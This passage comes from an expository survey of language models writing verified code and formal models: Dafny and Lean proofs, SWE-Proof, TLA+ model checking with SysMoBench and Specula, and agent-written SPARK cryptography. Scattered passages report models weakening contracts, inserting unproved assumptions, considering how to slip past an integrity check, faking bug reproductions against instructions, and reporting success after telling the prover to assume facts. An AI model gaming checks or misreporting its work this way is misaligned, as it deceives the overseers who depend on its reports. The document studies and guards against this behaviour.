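One of Qian and colleagues' Java programs finds the smallest element of an array. The model's loop invariant stated that some position already visited holds the current minimum, but the verifier OpenJML could not prove that each pass through the loop preserves this invariant. The repaired program records the position in a new variable, `minIdx`, and its invariant states that `a[minIdx]` equals the current minimum. The solver no longer has to find the position, and OpenJML accepted the program with its contract unchanged.

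The contract has to stay fixed during repair, because a model can otherwise weaken it to make the proof easier. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained open models to write verified programs. On the Dafny tasks, 10% to 45% of submissions failed an integrity check at the start of training, depending on model size. In most of these failures, the model had changed a contract it had been told to leave alone.

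The integrity check compares the submitted contract with the original and looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. In one task, where no program could satisfy the contract, the model inserted an unproved assumption, and the verifier then reported every obligation as proved. The integrity check caught the assumption. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the check.

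### Training on failed obligations

Ma, Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts the program, the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The researchers therefore give credit for partial proofs.

The system sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. For each category c, let N be the number of obligations that the task requires and e the number that the attempt leaves unproved. The partial score is

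Ω = sum of w × max(0, N − e) ÷ N over the categories, divided by the sum of the weights w.

When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task requires two postconditions, four safety checks and one termination proof, and an attempt proves all but one postcondition. Its score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 1.75, or about 0.71. The system sets the number of obligations, N, before the attempt, so adding easy ones, such as the invariant "true", does not raise the score.

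A complete proof that leaves the contract unchanged earns a bonus of 2 points. The penalty is 1 point for changing the contract and 3 for assuming what should be proved. An attempt that relies on such an assumption therefore scores lower than submitting nothing, which scores −1.5.

When the code is given and the model writes only the annotations, the system also tests them against those of a reference proof. It inserts each reference annotation as a separate assertion and uses the verifier to check whether the model's annotations imply it. Inserting a reference invariant as another loop invariant would not work, because the verifier may assume an invariant while proving that a loop iteration preserves it, so the inserted invariant would help to prove itself.

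The table shows the share of held-out tasks that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model completed on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. Every task includes the specification.

| Training | Proof for given code | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward for partial proofs | 76.7% | 93.5% |

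Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, completed 95.4% and 97.6%. Surprisingly, the trained model does better when it also has to write the code, likely in part because it can choose an implementation that is easy to prove. It also had help from a second model, trained only to write annotations, which added 4.8 points. When the first model submitted a program, the second rewrote its annotations, and the system kept the better version. In 165 of 1,589 held-out attempts, only the version with rewritten annotations passed.

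Training also made the model better at recovering from failure on the DafnyBench code-and-proof task. Among attempts whose first submission failed, the share that ended in a verified program rose from 38% early in training to 54% late in training.

The model also trained on SWE-Proof programs, which represent fixes to real Python projects. The share of tasks it completed rose from 56.3% to 100% when it wrote both code and proof, and from 3.1% to 68.8% when it only had to prove given code. These percentages fit a sample of 32 tasks, but not the 109 and 58 held-out tasks the paper describes. For example, 56.3% is 18 out of 32, but no whole number out of 109 gives that figure. If the sample was 32, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 91%. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its score on the held-out tasks, so all the trained results are somewhat optimistic.

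### Real bug fixes with a supplied specification

SWE-Proof adds formal specifications and proofs to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes reported bugs in Python projects. Verifying an entire project is impractical, so an agent translates only the changed functions into the verifier's language. It writes axioms to describe the unchanged functions that the changed ones call. The proof assumes these axioms, and the agent tests them by running the real functions. The corrected code must pass verification, and the original faulty code must fail it.

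One bug cut off part of a histogram because the plotting library computed the chart's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the bounds to contain every point and each side to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a program could return an enormous box and still pass.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python with type annotations; Velvet, which is built in Lean and uses an SMT solver; and Lean itself. A bug counts as fixed if the model's patch passes the project's hidden tests. For results that require verification, the model's translated code must also verify, and a panel of model judges must agree that this code matches the patch.

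| What the model receives | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Verifier; model writes the specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| The same, verification required | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Verifier and correct specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| The same, verification required | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

Giving the model a correct specification raised the rate by about 10 points, but having it write its own didn't help. Telling the model only which functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so part of the gain comes from that information. The agent that wrote the specifications had seen the correct patch and the hidden tests, so whoever supplies them in practice may not do as well. The researchers screened the specifications for clues to the patch, but a few still revealed more than the bug report did.

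Results were similar across the three verifiers, whereas in the 2025 study by Bursuc and colleagues, models did far worse in Lean than in Dafny. The two studies used different tasks, but the choice of verifier now seems to matter less for a strong model.

When other models audited the model's own specifications, only 46% passed with Nagini, 60% with Velvet and 61% with Lean. Most of the failures were weak specifications. A fix often changes several functions, but the specification covered only some of them, so the code could verify even when the rest of the fix was wrong. Of the specifications from failed fixes, 92% did not pass the audit, compared with 51% of those from successful fixes. A successful fix can therefore have a poor specification, in which case the proof adds little assurance.

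Hidden tests miss errors too. For patches written from the bug report alone, the researchers searched for inputs on which each accepted patch behaved differently from the official one. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the accepted patches, which lowered the share of bugs counted as fixed from 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of those differences may be harmless, since a bug report can allow more than one behaviour.

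Ma, Mikek and colleagues argue that only formal specifications solve this problem. With specifications in structured English, 97.8% of patches passed the tests, but only 80.0% passed the search for differences from the official patch. With formal specifications, requiring verification lowered the rate by 0.9 points on average. These are different checks, so the comparison doesn't establish that formal specifications are better. A patch can satisfy a formal specification and still differ from the official patch where the specification allows several results.

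A proof about the translated code also does not prove the patch itself correct. In a further experiment, Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to produce both the patch and the translated code. By the end of training, 87.2% of its translated programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of its patches passed the tests.

### When the model writes the specification too

In 2025, models were worse at proving code correct than at writing the code or its specification. When Ye and colleagues tested each stage separately on the Verina benchmark, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and adequate specifications for about half, but completed a proof for only 4.9%. These rates don't show how often a model would complete all three stages in sequence, because a mistake in the specification also affects the code and the proof.

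VeriCodeBench, by Qian and colleagues, has 100 problems each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, a model writes a contract from the requirement, then writes code that must verify against that contract. An SMT solver, rather than a language model, checks whether the contract covers the conditions that people listed for it.

These are averages across the four languages and four models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, Qwen3.6 Plus and Claude Sonnet 5:

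| Method | Conditions covered | Code verifies | Code verifies and all conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 72% | 71% | 44% |
| With repair | 72% | 80% | 47% |
| Model first lists the requirements | 78% | 66% | 46% |
| List and repair | 78% | 76% | 49% |
| Correct contract supplied, with repair | 100% | 93% | 93% |

Repair raised the share of programs that verify by 9 percentage points, but most of the extra programs had incomplete contracts, which repair can't fix because it can't change the contract. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, the number of verified programs rose from 34 to 60, while the number that also had a complete contract rose only from 8 to 11.

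Asking the model to list the requirements first made contracts more complete and proofs harder. For Kimi K2.7 Code in Rust, the share of conditions covered rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60.

In VeriCodeBench, 93% of programs verified when the contract was supplied, compared with 49% that verified with a complete contract when the models wrote their own. This gap is much larger than the 10 points in SWE-Proof because VeriCodeBench counts an incomplete contract as a failure, whereas SWE-Proof accepts one if the code verifies and the patch passes the tests. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 65.5% across the four languages. It scored 85% in Python but only 31% in C, where contracts must also state which memory a function may read and change.

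The scoring counts a required precondition as covered if it implies some of the preconditions the model wrote. Under the published formula, an additional precondition that excludes valid inputs, or even contradicts the others, would not lower the score. The 49% may therefore include proofs that cover fewer inputs than the requirement does.

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, start from existing code instead. An agent receives a Python program with its documentation and tests, and has to write a Lean version, theorems about its behaviour and proofs of those theorems. The main results cover up to 168 tasks per system:

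| System | Files Lean accepts | Stated theorems proved | Match with reference theorems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23.7% | 0.10 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single call | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.11 |

Lean accepts a file with gaps in its proofs if the model marks them with a placeholder, so a rate of 100% in the first column is weak evidence of correctness. Feedback from Lean helped the agents produce files that it accepts, but did not bring their theorems any closer to the references.

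The low match scores are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them by comparing each set of theorems with one reference set, but different theorems could also describe the program well. A separate model judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings, and a rank correlation of only 0.38. The references are also unfinished, since only about 57% of their theorems have been proved.

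These rates also go out of date quickly. Early models completed only one of the 161 tasks in CLEVER. By 2026, according to Miranda and colleagues, another group had reported that Claude Code solved nearly all of the benchmark when it could read Lean's error messages. That group also found faults in some of the benchmark's specifications and programs.

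## Model checking generated designs and code

A contract covers one call of one function. Locks, databases and network protocols involve several processes running at once, and many of their bugs appear only when the processes take their steps in a particular order. Tests rarely produce that order, and rerunning a test may not reproduce it. A model checker tries every order, but only in a model of the system.

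A model has variables, their starting values, and rules for how each step can change them. A state assigns a value to every variable, and a transition is one step from a state to the next. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the model can reach, such as "at most one process holds the lock". Most invariants express safety, meaning that nothing bad happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every process that asks for the lock gets it".

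Engineers often write such models in TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport designed for concurrent and distributed systems. Its standard checker, TLC, starts from the initial states and follows every possible step from each state until it finds no new ones. It checks the invariants in each new state and skips states it has already seen. By default, TLC checks all states one step from the start before those two steps away, and so on, so the first violation it finds is reached by the shortest possible run.

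### A lock that admits two processes

Suppose processes A and B share a flag, which is either free or taken. Each process repeats three steps:

1. Read the flag. If it is free, continue; otherwise, read it again later.
2. Set the flag to taken and enter.
3. Set the flag to free and leave.

Call a process "ready" if it has read "free" but has not yet set the flag. TLC finds these states, each written as the flag, then A, then B:

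| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (free, outside, outside) |
| 1 | (free, ready, outside), (free, outside, ready) |
| 2 | (taken, inside, outside), (free, ready, ready), (taken, outside, inside) |
| 3 | (taken, inside, ready), (taken, ready, inside) |
| 4 | (taken, inside, inside) |

The ninth state violates the invariant that at most one process is inside. TLC reports the run that leads there: A reads "free", B reads "free", A sets the flag and enters, and B sets the flag and enters. B enters because it read the flag before A set it.

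Suppose the model combines steps 1 and 2, so that a process reads the flag and sets it in a single step. Only three states are reachable: nobody inside, A inside, and B inside. The invariant holds in all three, so the check passes. But if the program reads and sets the flag in separate instructions, both processes can still enter.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes a TLA+ model that an AI agent wrote for a lock in Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust. The model takes the lock in one step, which is correct because the code calls `compare_exchange`, an operation that reads and sets the flag without letting another process act in between. The same model would be wrong for code that loads the flag and then stores a new value in separate operations.

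### The premises of a model check

| Premise | For the lock | What a pass can miss if the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Finite bounds | There are two processes | A fault that needs a third process |
| Atomicity | Reading and setting are one step | Another process acting between the two |
| Fairness | A process that can leave eventually leaves | A process that waits forever |
| Fault model | No process crashes | A process that crashes inside and leaves the flag taken |
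| Match between model and code | The program follows the three steps | Anything the program does differently |

Bounds are necessary because the number of states grows rapidly with the size of the model. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that TLC generated 1.9 billion states, 393 million of them distinct, for one module of CometBFT, a system that keeps replicated servers in agreement. Engineers therefore limit the number of servers, messages or crashes, or stop the search after a set number of steps.

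Without a fairness assumption, the model includes runs in which every process stops forever, and these runs violate almost any liveness property. Weak fairness rules them out by assuming that a step that stays possible eventually happens. For the one-step lock, this is enough to show that a process inside eventually leaves.

Weak fairness is not enough to show that B ever acquires the lock, since A may release and retake it each time before B tries. B's step is then possible only intermittently. Strong fairness assumes that a step that keeps becoming possible eventually happens, and under that assumption B does acquire the lock. But a simple lock of this kind doesn't guarantee that a waiting process will ever acquire it, so the check would rest on an assumption that the real lock may not meet.

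### Bounded model checking of source code

Bounded model checkers such as CBMC, for C, work on the source code, so nobody has to write a separate model. They limit the number of passes through each loop instead. Suppose a program copies n characters into a buffer with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and n can be anything up to 20:

```
i := 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] := text[i]
    i := i + 1
```

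With a bound of 5, the tool replaces the loop with five copies of its body, each of which runs only if i < n. It then uses a solver to search for an input that causes a write outside the buffer. Over five copies, i runs from 0 to 4, so no such input exists. The first out-of-bounds write goes to slot 8 on the ninth pass, so the tool would find it with a bound of 9.

The result also depends on how the tool treats runs that need more than five passes. It can assume that the loop has finished after the fifth copy, in which case the result covers only inputs with n ≤ 5. Or it can check that the loop has finished, using an unwinding assertion. This check fails for n = 6 because the bound is too small. If the check succeeds, no run needs more passes, and the result covers every input the program accepts. No bound is large enough for a server whose main loop never ends.

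The method needs no loop invariants, which language models often fail to supply. But it leaves runs that exceed the loop bound unchecked unless the unwinding assertion holds, whereas a proof with a loop invariant covers any number of iterations.

### Replaying recorded runs

When a model is separate from the code, engineers need evidence that the two match. They can get some from trace validation, which involves adding logging to the real system, recording its runs, and testing whether the model allows each recorded sequence of steps.

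For the faulty lock, a log might show both processes reading "free" and then both setting the flag. The one-step model cannot reproduce this because it doesn't allow B to set the flag once A has set it. The mismatch appears only if that order occurred in a recorded run. If each process set the flag immediately after reading it in every recorded run, every log would be consistent with the one-step model.

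SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, an article by members of the SysMoBench team, describes a finer version of the method. This version cuts each recorded run into windows, each containing a step and the states before and after it. TLC tests every window separately, which gives a pass rate for each kind of step. One kind of step in an Asterinas lock had no windows because the recorded runs never used it. Windows can also leave out part of the state, such as the middle entries of a log when the recording holds only its length and last entry.

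Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, had four Claude models describe the Asterinas spinlock, a lock that keeps retrying until it succeeds. The descriptions were in JavaScript instead of TLA+. All four passed a syntax check, an exploration limited to six steps, and three invariants that experts had written. Only replaying 28 windows from the real lock separated them:

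| Language model | Windows passed | Distinct states reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 of 28 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 of 28 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 28 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 28 | 1 |

Haiku's description rejected every step, so it satisfied the invariants only because it never left its initial state. The six windows it passed were those in which nothing changed. This problem was not visible in the checker's output, which showed 326,592 "states explored" for all four. That figure counted attempted steps, which depend only on the depth limit and the set of possible actions.

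Fable 5's description failed all 11 windows in which the real lock was released. Dubray treats this as a modelling defect, but the described release worked when the run began from the initial state. The release depended on an internal variable that the recorded windows didn't contain, and the replay could not restore it, so a failed window can reflect missing information in the recording. When Dubray asked instead for a plain function from one observable state to the next, all 40 descriptions of the spinlock and of a simple lock service passed every phase. None of 20 first attempts passed every phase for Etcd's Raft code, which keeps copies of a log consistent across several servers.

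### What SysMoBench measures

SysMoBench gives a language model the source code of a real system and asks for a TLA+ model of it. It covers eleven systems, and the scoring has four phases:

1. Syntax: the TLA+ parser accepts the model.
2. Runtime: TLC can execute the model, and its actions occur without errors.
3. Conformance: the model allows what the real system did in recorded runs.
4. Invariants: the model satisfies safety and liveness properties set for that system. A language model adapts each property to the names the TLA+ model uses.

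In the original paper, four language models from 2025 each scored at least 80% for conformance on the spinlock. On Etcd's Raft code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the last two phases. It scored 7.7% for conformance and 69.2% for invariants from a single prompt, with some repair of errors. When it first translated the code statement by statement, the scores rose to 15.4% and 92.3%.

Those last two figures show why the order of the phases matters. The TLA+ model satisfied nearly all the properties that Raft should have, but it reproduced few of the steps that Etcd's code takes. Checking the model against those properties would not reveal a bug in the remaining steps.

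Across the systems, the generated models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Cheng, Tang and colleagues trace many of the liveness failures to missing or incorrect fairness assumptions.

The SIGOPS article reports results for newer language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They have near-perfect syntax scores but average only about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. These averages do not come from the original paper. Scores vary widely, with invariant scores ranging from 16% to 81%, and the small locks are much easier than the distributed systems.

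The article's explanation is that the language models write down the textbook protocol instead of the code in front of them. Claude Sonnet's model of leader election in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, contained two such errors:

- When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote with the new one. The TLA+ model kept both, so it could reach states that ZooKeeper never enters. An error of this kind can cause a false alarm.
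- When a message arrives from a later election round, ZooKeeper first updates its own round number and then handles the message. The TLA+ model merged the two into a single condition that blocked every such message, so it could not follow an ordinary election. An error of this kind can hide a real bug.

The 46% average is already a poor guide to coding agents, which can read a repository and run tools. Cheng, Su and colleagues tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and no special tools on five systems, where it averaged 70% for conformance and 84% for invariants. Their own approach scored 100% on both. They wrote the invariants for these five systems themselves, and the systems differ from the benchmark's original eleven, so the gain over 46% does not precisely measure progress.

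### How Specula finds bugs

Specula, the system that scored 100%, directs coding agents to write TLA+ models of existing code and look for bugs with them. It proceeds as follows:

1. The agents propose invariants from the code, its comments, past bug reports and the revision history, and must cite evidence for each.
2. They write a reference model with enough detail to check those invariants.
3. For each risky situation, they derive a smaller model that leaves out or simplifies unrelated steps.
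4. They add logging to the system, record runs, and repair the models until they allow those runs.
5. TLC searches the smaller models for violations.
6. The agents try to make the real code follow the steps of each violation, and turn successful attempts into tests.

Step 1 matters because the textbook requirement may not apply. Raft normally requires servers to have a committed log entry on disk. MongoDB can be configured to count an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster but less durable. Specula found this choice in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant for MongoDB.

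The smaller models in step 3 keep the search manageable but add premises. One of them, built to look for out-of-date reads in Etcd's Raft code, sets the number of crashes to zero and replaces an election with a single step that picks a valid leader. A violation in such a model should also occur in the reference model, but finding none does not rule out violations that involve crashes or that arise partway through an election.

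Repairing a model to fit its logs, as in step 4, can make the model too permissive. The easiest repair is to allow more behavior, and a model that allowed everything would pass every log. For the Raft code in Kudu, a database, an agent made one log replay correctly by letting a server always overwrite the end of its own Raft log. In the repaired model, a delayed message could then erase committed entries. Specula caught this error because it also checks repaired models against the invariants. The correct repair overwrites entries only when they conflict.

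Cheng, Su and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems, mostly with Opus 4.8, and report 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had sent 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking revealed 200 of the bugs, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. Half of the violations that breadth-first search found took nine steps or fewer.

One confirmed bug was a deadlock in libgomp, the GCC compiler's library for running loops in parallel. It had been there for at least five years. When a thread wakes at a barrier, where threads wait for one another, the code should mark any unfinished work as pending. One path through the code skipped this, so the thread could go back to sleep with work still waiting. Checking the library took about six hours of computing and 1.5 hours of human review.

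On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code found two without special tools and three with the official TLA+ tools. Specula cost about 5 to 37 times as much per system as Claude Code without special tools, so part of its lead may come from working longer.

### False alarms

The paper says that Specula reports no false positives, because it reproduced the reported bugs in real code. For the 14 systems checked with the latest version, it reproduced all 136 bugs, though two had no visible consequences. Of the violations that reached the reproduction step, 47.5% turned out to be real, and the agents dismissed 48.8% as false alarms caused by errors in the model or the invariants.

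Reproducing a violation shows that the code breaks an invariant, but not that the developers meant the invariant to hold. For SONiC, an operating system for network switches, the agents inferred a rule that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. The rule needed four corrections, each after TLC found a legitimate exception. Confirmation from developers is therefore better evidence than reproduction, and developers have confirmed 68 bugs. Cheng, Su and colleagues had not yet reported 160 of the 249 bugs to developers, though 42 of the 249 were already known.

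The reproduction step also depends on the language model that carries it out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs, and 39 false ones reached the reproduction step. The agents dismissed 33 of these after failing to reproduce them. They faked reproductions of the other six by putting the running system into a state it could not reach by itself, which their instructions forbade. Cheng, Su and colleagues saw no faked reproductions with Opus 4.8.

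### Starting from a description

Someone designing a new system has no code to derive a formal model from and no logs to compare it with. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight language models to write TLA+ from descriptions taken from the comments of 26 published specifications. They used four kinds of prompt.

The highest parsing rate was 26.6%, from a prompt with three worked examples. The highest rate of passing TLC was 8.6% (56 of 650 attempts), from a different prompt that also explained the parts of a specification. With that second prompt, 162 attempts parsed.

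No attempt passed TLC with the other three prompts, but the researchers attribute at least 97% of those failures to problems in their own set-up, such as modules that TLC could not find. These results are therefore not evidence of the language models' ability. GPT-5 was tested only with the three worked examples. Its output parsed every time and passed TLC on seven of the 26 tasks (26.9%). All of these language models date from 2025 or earlier.

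Even 26.9% may overstate success, because a specification can pass TLC without matching its description. *TLA-Prover* (2026) notes that a specification whose only invariant is the constant "true" passes on every task. Its remedy is mutation testing, described earlier, in which a good specification must reject deliberately altered versions.

### Proving temporal properties

TLC checks a finite configuration, so it can miss a fault that appears only with more servers. A proof can cover every size. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translates TLA+ specifications into Verus, the verifier for Rust, and uses language models to prove their properties there. The properties use "always", "eventually" and "leads to", as in "B is waiting leads to B is inside", and the fairness assumptions are premises of the theorem.

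The translation matters because Verus can express both a specification and a Rust program, so a further proof could show that the program follows the specification. The researchers leave that proof to future work. Their proofs so far cover the translated design, not running code, and nothing guarantees that the translation is faithful to the original TLA+.

The study began with 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property. A program with fixed translation rules turned these into 5,160 usable tasks, and the language models proved 3,094 of them (60%). An agent that translated more freely produced 12,352 usable tasks. The models proved 98% of a sample of 500 of these, but the sample contained only properties already proved in the fixed-rule translation.

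The agent also judged 2,851 of the original properties unprovable. According to Strelbytska and colleagues, such properties more often hold only under an unstated assumption than are false. The assumption may be in TLC's configuration file or in the way TLC explores states. TLC could pass the property without anyone noticing the assumption, but a proof must state it as a premise.

The researchers then gave 40 of the proved properties to eleven language models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proved all 40 within three attempts. Liveness properties were the hardest overall. In the fixed-rule translation, the models together solved 58 of 110 liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the three kinds of safety property.

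These tasks included only properties that a language model had already proved, so a perfect score on them does not mean that language models can prove most properties of real designs. *TLAPS-Bench*, published in November 2026, uses TLA+'s own proof system and tests whether an agent can either prove a property of a real system's specification or find a counterexample. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best reported result, 44.3% within three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra reached 42.9%.

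## When the requirements are incomplete

A proof against an incomplete specification is still valid. It guarantees that for every input that satisfies the precondition, the program's output satisfies every stated postcondition. But it doesn't guarantee that the program meets the missing requirement, unless the stated ones entail it. It also guarantees nothing about inputs that violate the precondition.

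### How a requirement shrinks the set of acceptable programs

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, describe a specification by the outputs it allows. If Q is the postcondition and the input x satisfies the precondition, the allowed outputs are

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

A program is acceptable if its output for every such x is in A(x). Adding a requirement R removes from A(x) any outputs that don't satisfy R, so A(x) either shrinks or stays the same. If it stays the same for every x, the earlier requirements already entailed R.

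The example is a function that returns the position of the smallest element in a list, counting from 0. The only inputs considered are the lists [4, 2, 2] and [7, 7, 7]. The last column counts programs that give different outputs on these two lists.

| Requirement added | Allowed for [4, 2, 2] | Allowed for [7, 7, 7] | Acceptable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is a position in the list | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
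| No element is smaller than the one there | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| No earlier element is equally small | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Suppose the specification omits the rule about earlier elements. All six remaining programs find a smallest element, so code that needs only that element's value can rely on the proof. But if the list holds bids and the earliest of several equal bids should win, five of the six programs are wrong. The model may have written the correct one, but the proof doesn't show that it did.

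Silva and colleagues cite the example of IronFleet, a real distributed system verified in Dafny. The system recognised repeated requests and executed each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Another research team disabled the check for repeats with a small patch, and the faulty program still passed verification.

### Agent-written cryptography in SPARK

Partial specifications are normal in large verified projects. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of cryptography and network protocols that coding agents wrote in SPARK, the verifiable subset of Ada. The July 2026 report covers 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, and the verifier GNATprove proved all the obligations. Excluding a hash map that a person wrote, the totals are about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations.

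The agents were GPT-5.5 in Codex and later Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Starting from a published standard or a plain description, they wrote the tests, contracts, code and proof annotations. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code, contracts or proofs. The supervisor also had to watch for cheating. In one early module, an agent told GNATprove to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reported success. After a new rule forbade this, many places turned up where an agent had excluded code from proof altogether. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those for network sockets, so a human has to judge which ones are.

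SPARK offers three levels of guarantee:

- **Data flow:** the program gives every variable a value before reading it, and data moves between its parts only as declared.
- **Absence of run-time errors:** arithmetic never overflows, and the program never reads or writes outside an array.
- **Functional correctness:** the program computes the result its specification requires. The specification is often a ghost model, a mathematical description that exists only for the proof.

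An encryption routine that returns its input unchanged can satisfy the requirements on data flow and run-time errors. Similarly, a function that returns a 32-byte key could return any of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys for any input and still be free of run-time errors. Only a functional correctness requirement restricts which key it returns.

Every module is at least free of run-time errors:

| Module | Strongest property proved | Lines | Obligations |
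|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Functional correctness for the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange; absence of run-time errors for the rest, including all post-quantum schemes | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| IKEv2, for VPN connections | Absence of run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and a client for Matrix, a messaging protocol | Absence of run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
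| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for reading certificates and web requests; absence of run-time errors for signatures | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| SSH transport | Absence of run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map (human-written) | Functional correctness | 1,800 | 5,039 |

The hash map has about 2.8 proof obligations per line, compared with 0.3 for SSH. Some of that gap comes from the kind of code, but proving a full functional specification also creates obligations that proving freedom from run-time errors doesn't. The total number of obligations is therefore a poor guide to which requirements the proofs cover. No protocol in the collection has a proof that it follows its standard or that it is secure.

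### Defects that survived the proofs

SSH encrypts traffic with keys that both computers derive from the same four values. K is a shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, X is a letter that identifies the key, and the fourth value identifies the session. The standard requires hashing them in the order K, H, X, session, but the agent's code used K, X, H, session.

GNATprove discharged every obligation for this code. The opening handshake also appeared to work, because it depends only on H. The fault appeared when Philipp's SSH code exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and decryption failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error. A functional specification would have caught the mistake only if it specified the right order.

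FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, has several parameter sets for different security levels. The agent's routine for packing a message into a table of numbers always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest set. The proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs) for that set. The test vectors for the larger sets exposed the defect. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the only property proved for FrodoKEM was the absence of run-time errors, so the proofs contained no requirement about the encoding that could be wrong.

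Timing leaks don't affect the output. If a password check stops at the first wrong character, it gives the right answer, but its running time reveals how much of a guess was correct. No requirement on outputs alone can exclude such a program. Philipp's agents had to pass a separate check with two tools. TIMECOP looks for branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data, and dudect looks for statistical differences in running time. The report doesn't describe any particular leak the tools caught. It lists the check for AES, X25519 and FrodoKEM, among others, but not for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme.

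Timing can also become a formal requirement. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, discusses the requirement that no branch or memory access pattern depends on a secret key. Checking this requires a model of the program's branches and memory accesses as well as its outputs.

### The estimated saving

Philipp estimates from one comparison that the agents reduced the human time needed for verification by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior SPARK developer took about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, a factor of 40. Including time for review and for improving the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20.

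Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. An experienced developer might have needed less than six weeks, and the comparison doesn't measure the effort of proving functional correctness. The API fees for FrodoKEM, SSH and another post-quantum scheme totalled only about €150.

### Finding what is missing

Test vectors and independent implementations can expose a missing requirement because they come from outside the process that produced the code. Test vectors specify exact outputs, but only for the published inputs, as the FrodoKEM case showed.

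A team with no existing implementation to test against can have agents write several. *Jas* (2026) describes five versions of one application built from a shared specification. If two versions produce visibly different output, either the specification allows both outputs or at least one version has a bug.

Several versions of a program can also share a mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Forty-eight agent-written versions in three languages passed a screening test and then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

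The most common fault was in the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions used the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has radius 2.5. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but in their own analysis they trace this fault to a wrong shortcut in the code. Fewer faults came from a real ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

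Comparing versions still helped. Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, so every failure would have shown up as a disagreement somewhere in the full group. Comparing only two versions could have missed a failure, because many pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131.

### Comparing programs that all verify

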